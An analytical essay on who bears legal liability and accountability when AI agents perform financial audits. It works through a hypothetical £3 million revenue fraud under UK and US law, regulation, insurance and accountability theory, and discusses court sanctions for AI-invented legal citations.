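If an AI agent misses a material misstatement, the audit firm will usually have to pay for any losses that others can legally recover. Regulators can also discipline the firm and its partners, and a partner who knowingly or recklessly issued a false report can face prosecution. The AI's supplier will probably owe little or nothing. No court seems to have ruled on an audit performed by AI agents, so these conclusions are inferred from existing law.

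Much of the law on auditor liability depends on whether someone was careless, reckless or insincere, which is harder to prove when few people took part in the audit. The problem is greatest under US securities law, which treats an audit opinion as a statement that someone believes the accounts are right.

### A £3 million fraud

Suppose a sales manager at Aldermoor invents £3 million of sales to earn a bonus and forges the orders, dispatch notes and records of later payment. The AI agent matches these documents and reports no exceptions in revenue or receivables. Nobody asks the customers what they owe. The partner reads only the two workpapers the agent flagged, on the warranty provision and going concern, and signs a clean opinion. In fact, Aldermoor made almost no profit, and £3 million of its £7 million in receivables does not exist.

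Aldermoor relies on the accounts when it pays a £1 million dividend and £400,000 in bonuses, and a bank relies on them when it lends Aldermoor £2 million. A year later the fraud is discovered, Aldermoor becomes insolvent, and the bank recovers only £500,000.

### The company's claim

Aldermoor, or the liquidator who takes it over, can sue the audit firm for breach of contract and negligence. The claimant must prove that the firm failed to use reasonable care and that this caused a loss. The loss is the £1.4 million Aldermoor paid out because nobody found the £3 million misstatement, not the misstatement itself. Some claims are much larger. The liquidator of Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in 2018, claimed about £1.3 billion from its auditor, KPMG, which settled in 2023 for an undisclosed sum.

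The auditor's duty must also cover that kind of loss. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* describes a case in which Grant Thornton gave a building society wrong advice on how to account for interest rate swaps, contracts that protect against changes in interest rates. The society later had to pay to end the swaps. The UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the advice determined the scope of the duty, and that Grant Thornton was liable for those costs. But the court halved the damages because the society had also been careless (Conventus Law, 2021). One purpose of a statutory audit is arguably to prevent a company from paying dividends out of profits it never made. If Aldermoor's directors had ignored weak controls over sales, a similar reduction would cut its damages to £700,000.

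Whether the firm is liable could depend on how a court classifies the agent. If a trainee had carelessly accepted the forgeries, the firm would be liable even if the manager had supervised the trainee well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not treat software as negligent. The firm could therefore argue that it is liable only if its people were careless in choosing, testing or using the agent. If a court agreed, the firm could owe nothing for a mistake that would have cost it £700,000 had a trainee made it.

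A court would have good reason to reject this argument. The firm agreed to carry out an audit with reasonable care and skill, and Aldermoor did not accept a lower standard for the parts done by software. In *AI – the future of audit* (2026), Imogen Jones and Richard Highley of the law firm DAC Beachcroft expect courts to apply ordinary negligence principles, under which an AI system's error would probably not be a defence by itself. But they expect auditors to defend themselves by showing that they tested and monitored the tool, so the argument might still succeed. Aldermoor has an easier case if it concentrates on the firm's people, who should have contacted some customers.

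The firm cannot avoid the claim by disclaiming AI errors in its contract. The Companies Act voids any term that exempts an auditor from liability for negligence in the audit. It allows an agreement to limit the amount of liability, but shareholders must approve the agreement and the limit must be fair and reasonable.

*Companies Act 2006, Section 504* protects the partner from extra civil liability for signing, but not from disciplinary action or prosecution. A sole practitioner can still be sued, because they are personally the auditor.

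### Claims by lenders and investors

The bank has a weaker claim than Aldermoor because it had no contract with the auditor. The leading English case is *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), in which a company took over an electronics business and then alleged that the audited accounts had overstated the business's profits. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed the buyer no duty of care, because a statutory audit was meant to help shareholders as a group supervise the directors, not to guide investment decisions.

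In the best-known American case, *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a New York court rejected a lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". American states have since taken different approaches.

| Approach | Outsiders who can sue for negligence | Aldermoor's bank |
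|---|---|---|
| England, after *Caparo* | Those to whom the auditor accepted responsibility for a known purpose | Probably cannot sue |
| New York, after *Ultramares* | Those the auditor knew would rely on the accounts for a particular purpose, and with whom it had some direct dealings | Can sue only if the firm dealt with it about the loan |
| Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many states follow | A limited group that the auditor knew would receive the accounts for a certain kind of transaction | Can sue if the firm knew the accounts were for a loan |
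| Foreseeability, in a few states | Anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable | Probably can sue |

The same tests apply when AI performs the audit, but an AI agent's messages could affect whether they are met. If the bank emailed the audit firm about Aldermoor's receivables and an agent automatically replied that they were sound, the bank could argue that the firm had dealt with it directly and accepted responsibility. A firm that lets agents write to outsiders could therefore take on duties that no partner intended.

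### Section 11 and section 10(b)

Aldermoor is a private British company, so most US securities law does not apply to it. Suppose instead that it had sold shares to the American public and had included the audit report in its registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets buyers sue an accountant who consented to be named as having certified the accounts. They need not prove that the accountant was careless or dishonest. If Aldermoor sold two million shares at $10 each and they were worth $6 when the buyers sued, damages could reach $8 million. The auditor can reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, so if Aldermoor is insolvent, the buyers could seek all of it from the auditor.

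The auditor has a defence if it can prove that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable ground to believe "and did believe" that the accounts were true. At level 3, the firm would need to show that an investigation in which no person looked at revenue was reasonable. At level 4, it would also have to show who held the belief.

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers fraud in securities trading generally and is harder to use against auditors. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a brokerage had stolen from customers and allowed nobody else to open his mail. The customers argued that a proper audit would have found this rule and exposed the fraud, but conceded that the auditor had been only negligent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had to show an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, not just negligence. It did not decide whether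 recklessness could be enough, but lower courts have since held that it can.

Recklessness requires far more than a mistake. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1998), one court required proof that the audit was so deficient that it amounted to "no audit at all", or that the auditor made judgements no reasonable accountant would have made. A firm that tested its agent thoroughly and reviewed the important workpapers would not meet that standard just because the agent missed a clever forgery.

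The accounting firm BDO's 2013 audit of the insurer AmTrust is a more relevant case for the partner who does not read the file. Investors alleged that partners had signed workpapers without reviewing them and issued the opinion before the team had finished the audit. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that BDO's statement that it had followed PCAOB standards was too general to matter to investors. The court reversed itself in October 2024 and let the claim proceed (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Amends Prior Opinion and Vacates Dismissal of Certain Claims*, 2024). It found that investors had adequately alleged recklessness by claiming that people at BDO knew the audit fell short and concealed it.

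Under the new ruling, investors did not have to link the false statement to particular errors in AmTrust's accounts to show that it was material. The US Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal in October 2025. According to the American Bar Association's *Accounting Firms Face Increased Exposure to Securities Fraud Claims* (2025), investors must still prove recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss, and it is unclear whether every false statement about following the standards would be material.

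Aldermoor's audit report would contain the same statement about PCAOB standards, and it would probably be false because the partner did not personally review enough of the file. The open question is whether the partner was reckless. Signing despite knowing that the standards required more review would be close to the conduct alleged in the BDO case. If the partner honestly thought that a well-tested agent made further review unnecessary, signing looks more negligent than reckless.

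### Whose belief the opinion states

An auditor can be honestly wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had stated that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability under section 11 in other ways:

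- The speaker did not hold the belief. Every opinion affirms one fact, that the speaker "actually holds the stated belief".
- The opinion contains a false fact, such as a statement that the company uses a patented technology when it does not.
- It omits facts about its basis, which makes it misleading. If a company states that it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer, investors may wrongly assume that it made a proper inquiry.

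A federal appeals court later applied *Omnicare* to audit opinions because they involve considerable judgement, as A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal* explains.

At level 3, the partner sincerely believes that Aldermoor's accounts are right because the agents found little wrong, but the basis for that belief is weak. Investors probably expect an auditor to have considered the evidence on revenue, just as they expect a company to have consulted a lawyer. The firm could reduce the risk of misleading them by disclosing in its report how it used AI, since the Court held that investors read an opinion together with its disclaimers and in light of industry custom. If AI audits became common and investors understood how they worked, leaving out these details might no longer mislead anyone. But disclosure would not excuse a breach of auditing standards.

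The report also does not have to mention every doubt. In another of the Court's examples, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it. A company that does not disclose the junior lawyer's doubts has not misled investors. The same might apply if one of an agent's ten runs produced a result that cast doubt on Aldermoor's receivables, provided that the auditor had investigated and resolved the conflict.

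At level 4 no person has formed any belief, and a court could take one of three views:

1. **The opinion is false.** It affirms that the speaker holds a belief, and nobody does. This follows most directly from the wording of *Omnicare*.
2. **The opinion is not false on this ground.** As A&O Shearman reports it, the appeals court's test requires the auditor to have held a belief inconsistent with the opinion. Having no belief is not the same as having an inconsistent one.
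3. **The firm believes what its system concluded.** Companies already form views through committees and procedures, and a court could treat an agent's conclusion as the firm's. But courts have normally found a company's beliefs in the minds of its people.

Under section 11, the choice between the first two views may matter less than it seems. Even if the opinion is not false, it omits that no person considered the evidence, which most investors would want to know. The choice matters even less if the accounts turn out to be right. The Court noted that section 11 imposes no liability for a correct opinion, even if the speaker did not believe it. A false statement that the audit followed PCAOB standards could still lead to legal trouble, as it did for BDO.

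A firm probably could not avoid liability for fraud under Section 10(b) by leaving everything to software with no intentions that the law recognises, because the people who set up the system would know that it issued statements of belief that nobody held. Older law supports this. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English law has treated a false statement made without belief in its truth as fraud. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo accepted that accountants could be liable for fraud if they claimed knowledge they did not have.

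### Discipline

Regulators can punish a bad audit even if nobody has lost money. Because Aldermoor is a private company, its auditor's professional body would normally investigate, while the FRC deals with listed companies and other cases of public interest. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

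Jones and Highley expect the FRC to ask for a firm's records on its AI tool, including the team's reasons for trusting the results. An investigation would probably extend beyond the team to the firm's system of quality management. At Aldermoor, a regulator might blame the people who approved the agent more than the partner if the firm's manual wrongly told partners they didn't need to read unflagged workpapers.

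In the US, the PCAOB can fine, suspend or bar firms and individuals. Its Rule 3502 applies to people who directly and substantially contribute to their firm's violation. Until 2024, a firm could be liable for negligence, but these individuals were liable under the rule only if they had been at least reckless. The PCAOB (2024) lowered the standard for individuals to negligence. McGowan (2024) reports in *Audit Insider* that the SEC approved the change with two of its five commissioners opposed.

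The new standard could matter for AI because a manager who approves an agent after careless testing may unintentionally cause bad audits. It would cover only people who count as associated with the audit firm, which probably excludes most engineers at an outside supplier.

US law allows the most severe PCAOB sanctions only for intentional or reckless conduct or for repeated negligence. If one badly tested agent produces errors in 200 audits, a regulator could count 200 negligent acts. The firm would answer that it made one mistake, when it approved the agent. Which view is better may depend on whether the partners on those audits had a chance to notice the problem.

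The PCAOB is reorganising its enforcement staff, and one of five new units is to deal with "super intelligence" (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026). The PCAOB has also restricted the naming of audit clients in settled cases (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026), so investors may not always learn which audits were at fault.

### Crime

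*Companies Act 2006, Section 507* (2006) makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to include something materially misleading, false or deceptive. Government guidance on the offence helps prosecutors decide whether to bring a case or leave the matter to the auditor's regulator.

The UK government regards recklessness as a very high hurdle. According to ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions*, recklessness covers only auditors who knew that what they did, or failed to do, carried unreasonable risks. Aldermoor's partner would probably not be guilty merely for trusting the agent too much. That could change if the partner had signed after seeing test results showing that the agent accepted most forged invoices.

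When a firm is the auditor, section 507 covers only its directors, members, employees and agents who are eligible to audit the company. "Agent" means someone who acts for the firm. Neither an AI agent nor an engineer without an audit qualification is eligible. If such an engineer secretly stopped the software from flagging suspicious sales, and the partner didn't know, nobody would have committed an offence under this section. Prosecutors might still charge the engineer with fraud, but section 507 rests on the assumption that someone with an auditor's training controls what the report contains.

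### How the standard of care could move

In a negligence claim, a court asks what a reasonably competent auditor would have done at the time. Professional standards and common practice strongly influence the answer, so it will change as firms adopt AI, and a firm may one day be at fault for not using it. A firm can already be at fault for relying on AI too much.

There is a strong case that the firm relied too heavily on the agent at Aldermoor, because nobody asked customers to confirm what they owed, which is an old and inexpensive test. Under PCAOB standards, auditors must normally confirm receivables with customers or get evidence directly from another outside source. The firm was also careless if its tests showed that the agent often accepted forgeries and it added no other checks, or if it never tested for forgeries at all.

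The argument about failing to use AI has a precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tugs had reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

A later American formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A precaution is worth taking if

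cost < chance of harm × size of harm

where the chance is how much the precaution reduces the risk. Suppose that running an agent over all of Aldermoor's sales and investigating its flags would take 99 hours, as in the earlier example, at £60 an hour. The cost is about £6,000. Suppose also that it would raise the chance of catching a fraud by 30 percentage points, and that an undetected fraud costs £1.4 million. If 1 in 100 companies like Aldermoor has such a fraud, the expected saving is

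0.01 × 0.30 × £1,400,000 = £4,200

which is less than the cost. If warning signs raised the chance of fraud to 5%, the saving would be £21,000 and the agent would clearly be worth using. Courts rarely calculate like this, and English courts do not use the formula as a rule. But it shows why cheap software does not automatically make an auditor negligent for doing without it, since people still have to investigate what the software finds.

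For now, a claim that an auditor should have used AI would be hard to win in the UK. Jones and Highley describe a growing gap between the six largest firms, which have invested heavily, and a wider market that is mostly waiting. As long as many competent firms work without AI agents, a court will hesitate to call an auditor careless for doing so. Aldermoor would also have to show that an agent would have caught the fraud, which is doubtful if the forgeries were good enough to fool it.

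### Recovering the loss from the AI supplier

If the firm has to pay Aldermoor £700,000, it may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but its contract with the supplier will probably prevent it from recovering most of it. Software suppliers commonly exclude indirect losses and limit their total liability to about a year's fees. If the firm pays £50,000 a year for the agent, it would recover at most £50,000, or 7% of what it paid Aldermoor. A UK court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but it is less likely to do so for a large audit firm that could have negotiated.

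The audit firm bears most of the risk because it cannot freely limit its liability to Aldermoor, while the supplier can limit its liability to the firm. Jones and Highley think liability is unlikely to shift to suppliers, though nobody has tested this in court. Alys Jones reports in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the ICAEW wants more clarity on where developers' responsibilities end and users' begin.

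Section 11 would not help the firm either, because a defendant who pays can recover a share only from someone the buyers could have sued for the same loss. The statute lists who can be sued, and an AI supplier is not on that list unless it agreed to be named as having certified part of the registration statement. A sensible supplier would refuse to agree to that.

Aldermoor also could not easily sue the supplier directly. The two have no contract, and English law rarely allows negligence claims for purely financial loss without a special relationship between the parties.

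The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so neither Aldermoor nor an individual shareholder could use it to claim for losses from misstated accounts.

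### Insurance

Audit firms buy professional indemnity insurance against negligence claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These matter little to auditors because they apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage.

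The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which is more worrying because it is intended for professional liability policies, among others, and applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. If Aldermoor's auditor had a policy with this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because the agent had tested the invoices. It might even refuse if the agent had only summarised contracts, provided Aldermoor's claim mentioned this. UK audit firms are better protected because their professional bodies require insurance on minimum terms, but any cover they buy above the minimum may contain exclusions.

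Even a policy with no AI exclusion may pay too little if an agent repeats the same mistake, because many policies treat claims with a common cause as one claim. Suppose a firm has cover of £10 million per claim, and the agent that missed Aldermoor's fraud missed similar frauds at 29 other companies. If each of the 30 companies recovers £700,000, the firm owes £21 million. If the insurer treats the 30 claims as one, it pays £10 million and the firm must pay the other £11 million. Insurers would be less likely to combine claims arising from 30 unrelated mistakes by trainees.

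### The Deloitte Australia refund

The best-known case of AI errors in a large accounting firm's paid work is a consultancy report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government in 2025, for about A$440,000. The report was about a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

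Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. The software's developer does not appear to have paid anything, which fits the expectation that the professional firm bears the cost.

The case is a poor guide to what a wrong audit would cost. The department was the client and could settle the matter through its contract, whereas investors and lenders who rely on an audit may lose much more and have no contract with the auditor. The errors would also have been harder to find in an audit. Rudge could check the references because the government had published the report, but normally only the firm, inspectors and parties to a lawsuit see the evidence in an audit file.

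## Why accountability is thought to need a person

Liability rules determine who pays when an audit is wrong. Accountability also requires someone to explain the audit and face judgement on it, and many people in accounting think that only a human can do this. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer at the accounting software company Sage, says in Accounting Today's *What can AI do, anyway?* that AI can't be accountable for outcomes, so a human must always be in the loop.

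There are good arguments for having people who consider the important evidence in an audit and who have something to lose if they do it badly. These arguments do not show that only humans can be accountable, since audit firms already are, or that a human signature is enough by itself. Courts have punished hundreds of lawyers for filing citations that AI invented, and the number of cases is still rising.

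### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the £3 million fraud at Aldermoor, one could call the sales manager, the AI agent, the partner and the audit firm responsible, but in different senses:

- The sales manager's forgeries caused the misstatement, and the agent's failure to notice them helped it survive. Causing harm does not imply deserving blame, since a storm can cause harm too.
- The partner was responsible for a task, the review of the file, whether or not anything went wrong.
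- The firm may be liable to Aldermoor for £700,000. Liability does not always require personal fault, as when an employer pays for a trainee's carelessness.
- The partner and the firm are accountable, because they must explain what they did to a regulator that can punish them.

An AI agent can cause an outcome, and a firm can assign it a task. But the agent cannot be liable without legal personality, which no AI system has. Whether it could be accountable depends on what accountability involves.

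### What accountability involves

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the EU, but the definition suits auditors well. Their forums include courts, professional bodies and regulators such as the FRC and the PCAOB.

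Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements, which the table applies to Aldermoor's audit.

| Element | AI agent | Audit firm | Engagement partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with a forum | No, regulators oversee firms and people | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation to account | No, the firm has it | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining and justifying | Can generate reasons, which may not be how it reached its answer | Yes, through its people and files | Only if the partner considered the evidence |
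| Its own conduct | Arguably | Yes, including work by staff and software | Yes, including direction and review |
| Answering questions | Yes, while the supplier offers the model | Yes | Yes |
| Receiving judgement | Inspectors can judge its work | Yes | Yes |
| Facing consequences | The firm can withdraw it, but it has no money or licence to lose | Damages, fines, loss of registration | Fines, exclusion, prosecution |

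The firm meets all seven, so accountability in this sense does not require a human. Bovens expressly allows the actor to be an organisation. The agent fails mainly on obligation and consequences, which are legal arrangements that a legislature could in principle change.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens thinks that without possible consequences, an actor merely provides information. Even if consequences aren't required, the duty to answer an inspector's questions would belong to the firm, not the AI agent.

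Transparency is not enough either, because publishing information does not ensure that any forum will examine it. A complete log of the agent's work helps Aldermoor's shareholders only if an inspector, a court or someone else uses it. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An agent that cites its sources and admits uncertainty may show something like the virtue, but this does not give anyone the power to call it to account.

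Outsiders also often struggle to work out who in an organisation did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation to account, its most senior person, every member, or each individual according to their contribution. Audit law combines several of these approaches. The firm pays damages, the partner answers for the audit as a whole, and the PCAOB can discipline individuals who contributed to a violation.

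Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest kind, because punishing the person at the top for everything can mean punishing them for other people's faults. AI agents make it harder to match the penalty to the fault. If a trainee had accepted the forged orders, a regulator could judge the trainee's work and the partner's supervision separately. With an agent, the partner is the most visible person left to blame, although others in the firm chose and tested the agent.

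### The argument for a human signatory

The argument for requiring a human signature goes beyond Bovens's definition:

1. People can rely on an audit opinion only if whoever issues it is accountable for it.
2. Sanctions deter only those with something to lose.
3. Only someone who held the reasons for a conclusion can explain it.
4. The public trusts auditors because a regulator can withdraw their licence.
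5. An AI system has nothing to lose, holds no reasons and has no licence.
6. So a human being must sign.

Even if the first five claims are true, the last does not follow, because the firm could sign instead. Holding the firm accountable would also partly answer each of the three claims about deterrence, explanation and licences.

**Deterrence.** AI "does not experience consequences", as CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Can Model Behavior — But It Can’t Bear Responsibility* puts it. But a firm has no feelings either, and fines still deter it because its owners lose money. In simple terms, a penalty deters careless work if

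saving from careless work < chance of having to pay × penalty

Suppose the firm saves £5,000 by not reviewing Aldermoor's unflagged workpapers, with a 1 in 200 chance that this causes a failure someone discovers. To deter the firm, the penalty would have to exceed £5,000 ÷ 0.005, or £1 million. The law could make the firm deposit a bond of that size, which it would forfeit if the audit failed. Or it could make the firm strictly liable, so that it had to pay for any material misstatement it missed, however careful it had been. Strict liability would also avoid the difficulty of proving carelessness when software did most of the audit, though it would probably raise audit fees.

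Financial penalties do not deter everyone, however. A small firm may not have £1 million to lose, an insurer may pay most of the bill, and the partners who saved the £5,000 may have retired before anyone discovers the failure. A personal ban, like the ten-year exclusion of KPMG's lead partner on Carillion, is harder to pass on to someone else. A bond could therefore replace some of the deterrence of personal sanctions, but probably not all of it, and paying it would not explain what went wrong.

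In a large conventional audit, no single person knows all the reasons behind the work, so the firm uses the audit file to explain it. The firm can explain an AI agent's work in the same way.

This reply explains how the firm did the work better than it explains why the firm thought the work was good enough. If no person considered whether the £600,000 of obsolete pump parts would sell, the firm can show an inspector the agent's reasoning, but its only reason for accepting that reasoning is that the agent usually does well in tests. That may be a fair reason for matching invoices, but it is a poor one for a significant judgement. The explanation argument therefore supports having a person consider significant judgements, but it does not require anyone to know every reason behind the audit.

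The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* cites a "rigorous licensure regime" as a reason to trust accountants. But regulators also require firms to register, and can withdraw their registration. A regulator could also license particular versions of an AI agent.

Withdrawing a licence protects the public from a bad auditor and deters other auditors from doing bad work. Banning an AI agent would also protect the public, but it would not directly deter other agents. A regulator might also hesitate to ban an agent that thousands of audits depend on, because the ban could delay them all, whereas striking off one partner affects a few.

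This counts against level 4, where nobody at the firm has considered the evidence, but it doesn't rule out the American arrangement, in which the firm signs a public company's audit report.

### The responsibility gap

A firm that accepts liability might still be unable to find anyone who deserves the blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines that learn make this unavoidable:

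1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had suitable control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible.

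One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

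The third step only partly fits audit agents. A firm can keep the same version of an agent and test it before use, although the firm cannot predict every answer. The firm also chooses which work to give the agent, and can fairly be blamed for a reckless choice.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the gap is smaller in law. The law can make a firm pay for harm it could not have prevented, whereas blaming someone for such harm seems unfair. The later *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed separate criteria for purely legal responsibility.

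In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers whether a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this solution because the software is meant for places without an expert, and adds that nobody would need such machines if each one could have an expert in control.

Auditing is different because the law already requires a qualified person, and an agent can be useful even if that person checks its work. Huang and colleagues' agents took minutes to complete workpapers that auditors estimated would take hours by hand. If a proper review takes less time than doing the work from scratch, the firm can save time and still have someone who can fairly be held responsible.

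### When the partner becomes a crumple zone

A human who is nominally in charge may not have enough control to deserve the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators misread the signs and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers' account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had cut corners on maintenance.

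A signing partner fits the description if the partner could not realistically have prevented the failure but still takes most of the blame. At Aldermoor, this depends on what the firm let the partner know and do.

| What happened | Could the partner have prevented the failure? | Is the partner a moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner had time to read the revenue workpaper but did not open it | Probably | No, the partner deserves blame |
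| The firm allowed ten hours to check 594 flagged invoices | Only by demanding more time or refusing to sign | Partly |
| The firm knew that the agent accepted most forgeries and hid this from partners | Probably not | Yes, if regulators punish only the partner |

In the middle case, at ten minutes per invoice, the partner can check only 60 of the 594 invoices in ten hours, so the other 534 go unchecked however careful the partner is.

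Partners usually have more power than the operators at Three Mile Island did. They have weeks rather than minutes to decide, can refuse to sign, and often own part of the firm. A partner who signs despite having too little time has made a choice, although refusing could hurt their career. The fair response is to hold the partner accountable for that choice and the managers accountable for setting the ten-hour limit.

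Existing UK law already prevents part of the problem, because the firm normally pays damages, not the partner. At most, the partner faces discipline and reputational harm for failures they had little control over.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts provide the best evidence of what happens when professionals must answer for AI output. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, but since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, many have filed citations to cases that AI systems invented. Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material.

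The lawyers' duty to check their filings made it easy to decide who was responsible. In two cases in April 2026, courts ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each even though they had used tools from LexisNexis, an established legal research company. Another lawyer blamed malware on his computer and had to pay $1,500. An audit partner who blames a reputable supplier should expect similar treatment.

But the filings have not declined. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465, more than twice that of 2025. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) counts both confirmed and suspected cases.

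Most cases worldwide involve people without lawyers. According to American Legal Blogger, only 496 of the 1,598 cases recorded by 9 June 2026 involved licensed lawyers. The full total, 2,184 by 10 October (Vaquill, 2026), therefore overstates how often professionals fail to check.

Some penalties have become severe. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 in penalties on one lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Pfefferkorn observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training.

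Sanctions may deter lawyers even though the number of incidents is rising, because more lawyers now use AI and judges may look harder for invented cases. If AI use had grown tenfold while incidents doubled, the risk per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by 80%. Nobody seems to have measured how many filings involve AI, so the deterrent effect cannot be determined from these figures. The figures do show that responsibility and the risk of losing a licence are not enough to make every professional check their work.

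Deterrence could be weaker in auditing than in law because mistakes are harder to find. An opposing lawyer can check a citation in minutes and has a strong incentive to do so, whereas an audit file is confidential and a missed fraud may stay hidden for years. By the formula above, a lower chance of discovery requires a larger penalty. However, audit firms have internal reviewers and regular inspections, which many lawyers do not.

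A Delaware case from November 2026 also shows how a court can avoid creating a moral crumple zone. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. An audit regulator could likewise find a partner responsible and still base the penalty on what the partner had been able to check.

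### Why sign-off keeps work inside audit firms

Accountability may also determine which companies do audit work. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that traditional firms will still be needed for work that someone must defend afterwards, even though AI agents make it cheap to combine services from different suppliers. If they are right, Aldermoor would still need a traditional audit firm, even if it could buy invoice matching from one supplier and contract analysis from another.

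They use the term "accountability assets" for the things that make such a defence possible, including evidence trails, review procedures and the authority to sign. Whether a firm can outsource work depends on how hard the work is to verify and whether responsibility for it can be transferred too. A firm can safely buy a tool that extracts dates from invoices, because errors are easy to detect. It should keep control of the valuation of the pump parts, because checking that takes expertise and the firm remains responsible for the opinion.

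The paper presents a theory with illustrations and does not measure what firms do. It explains why accountable organisations keep the work, but does not show that a human must sign.

Its warning about control is more useful. If the supplier's platform holds the logs, the review screens and the sign-off records, the audit firm may remain responsible for its work without the means to defend it. The whole firm would be in much the same position as Elish's operators.

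Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into informal instructions to agents. Suppose one team at the firm tells its agent to ignore differences below £500, and another sets the limit at £5,000. Unless someone records, tests and approves these instructions, the firm may later be unable to explain why it treated two companies differently.

### Whether AI can audit itself

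Accountants argued in 2026 about whether anyone can be properly accountable for relying on AI that no independent body has certified. In Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, Jim Germer compares AI developers to companies that vouched for their own accounts before the 1929 crash. An auditor must be independent, have full access to the records and apply someone else's standard. Germer argues that AI meets none of these conditions because the developer defines reliability, trains the system to achieve it and reports the results. The accountant who signs then takes on the developer's liability without being paid for it.

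In *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* (Accounting Today), Germer proposes auditing the system that produces the outputs, including its training objectives and evaluation criteria, rather than every output.

Germer is right that a developer's own assurances are weak evidence, and that a signature does not make an unreliable tool reliable. But he overstates the case when he calls the arrangement a closed loop, because audit firms can test agents themselves, and Huang and colleagues tested models that other companies had built. The developer does not control these tests, though they are not the independent certification Germer wants, since audit firms and AI start-ups have interests of their own.

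He also quotes chatbots that agreed he could not fully verify their reliability. This adds little because, by his own reasoning, a system's statements about itself are not independent evidence.

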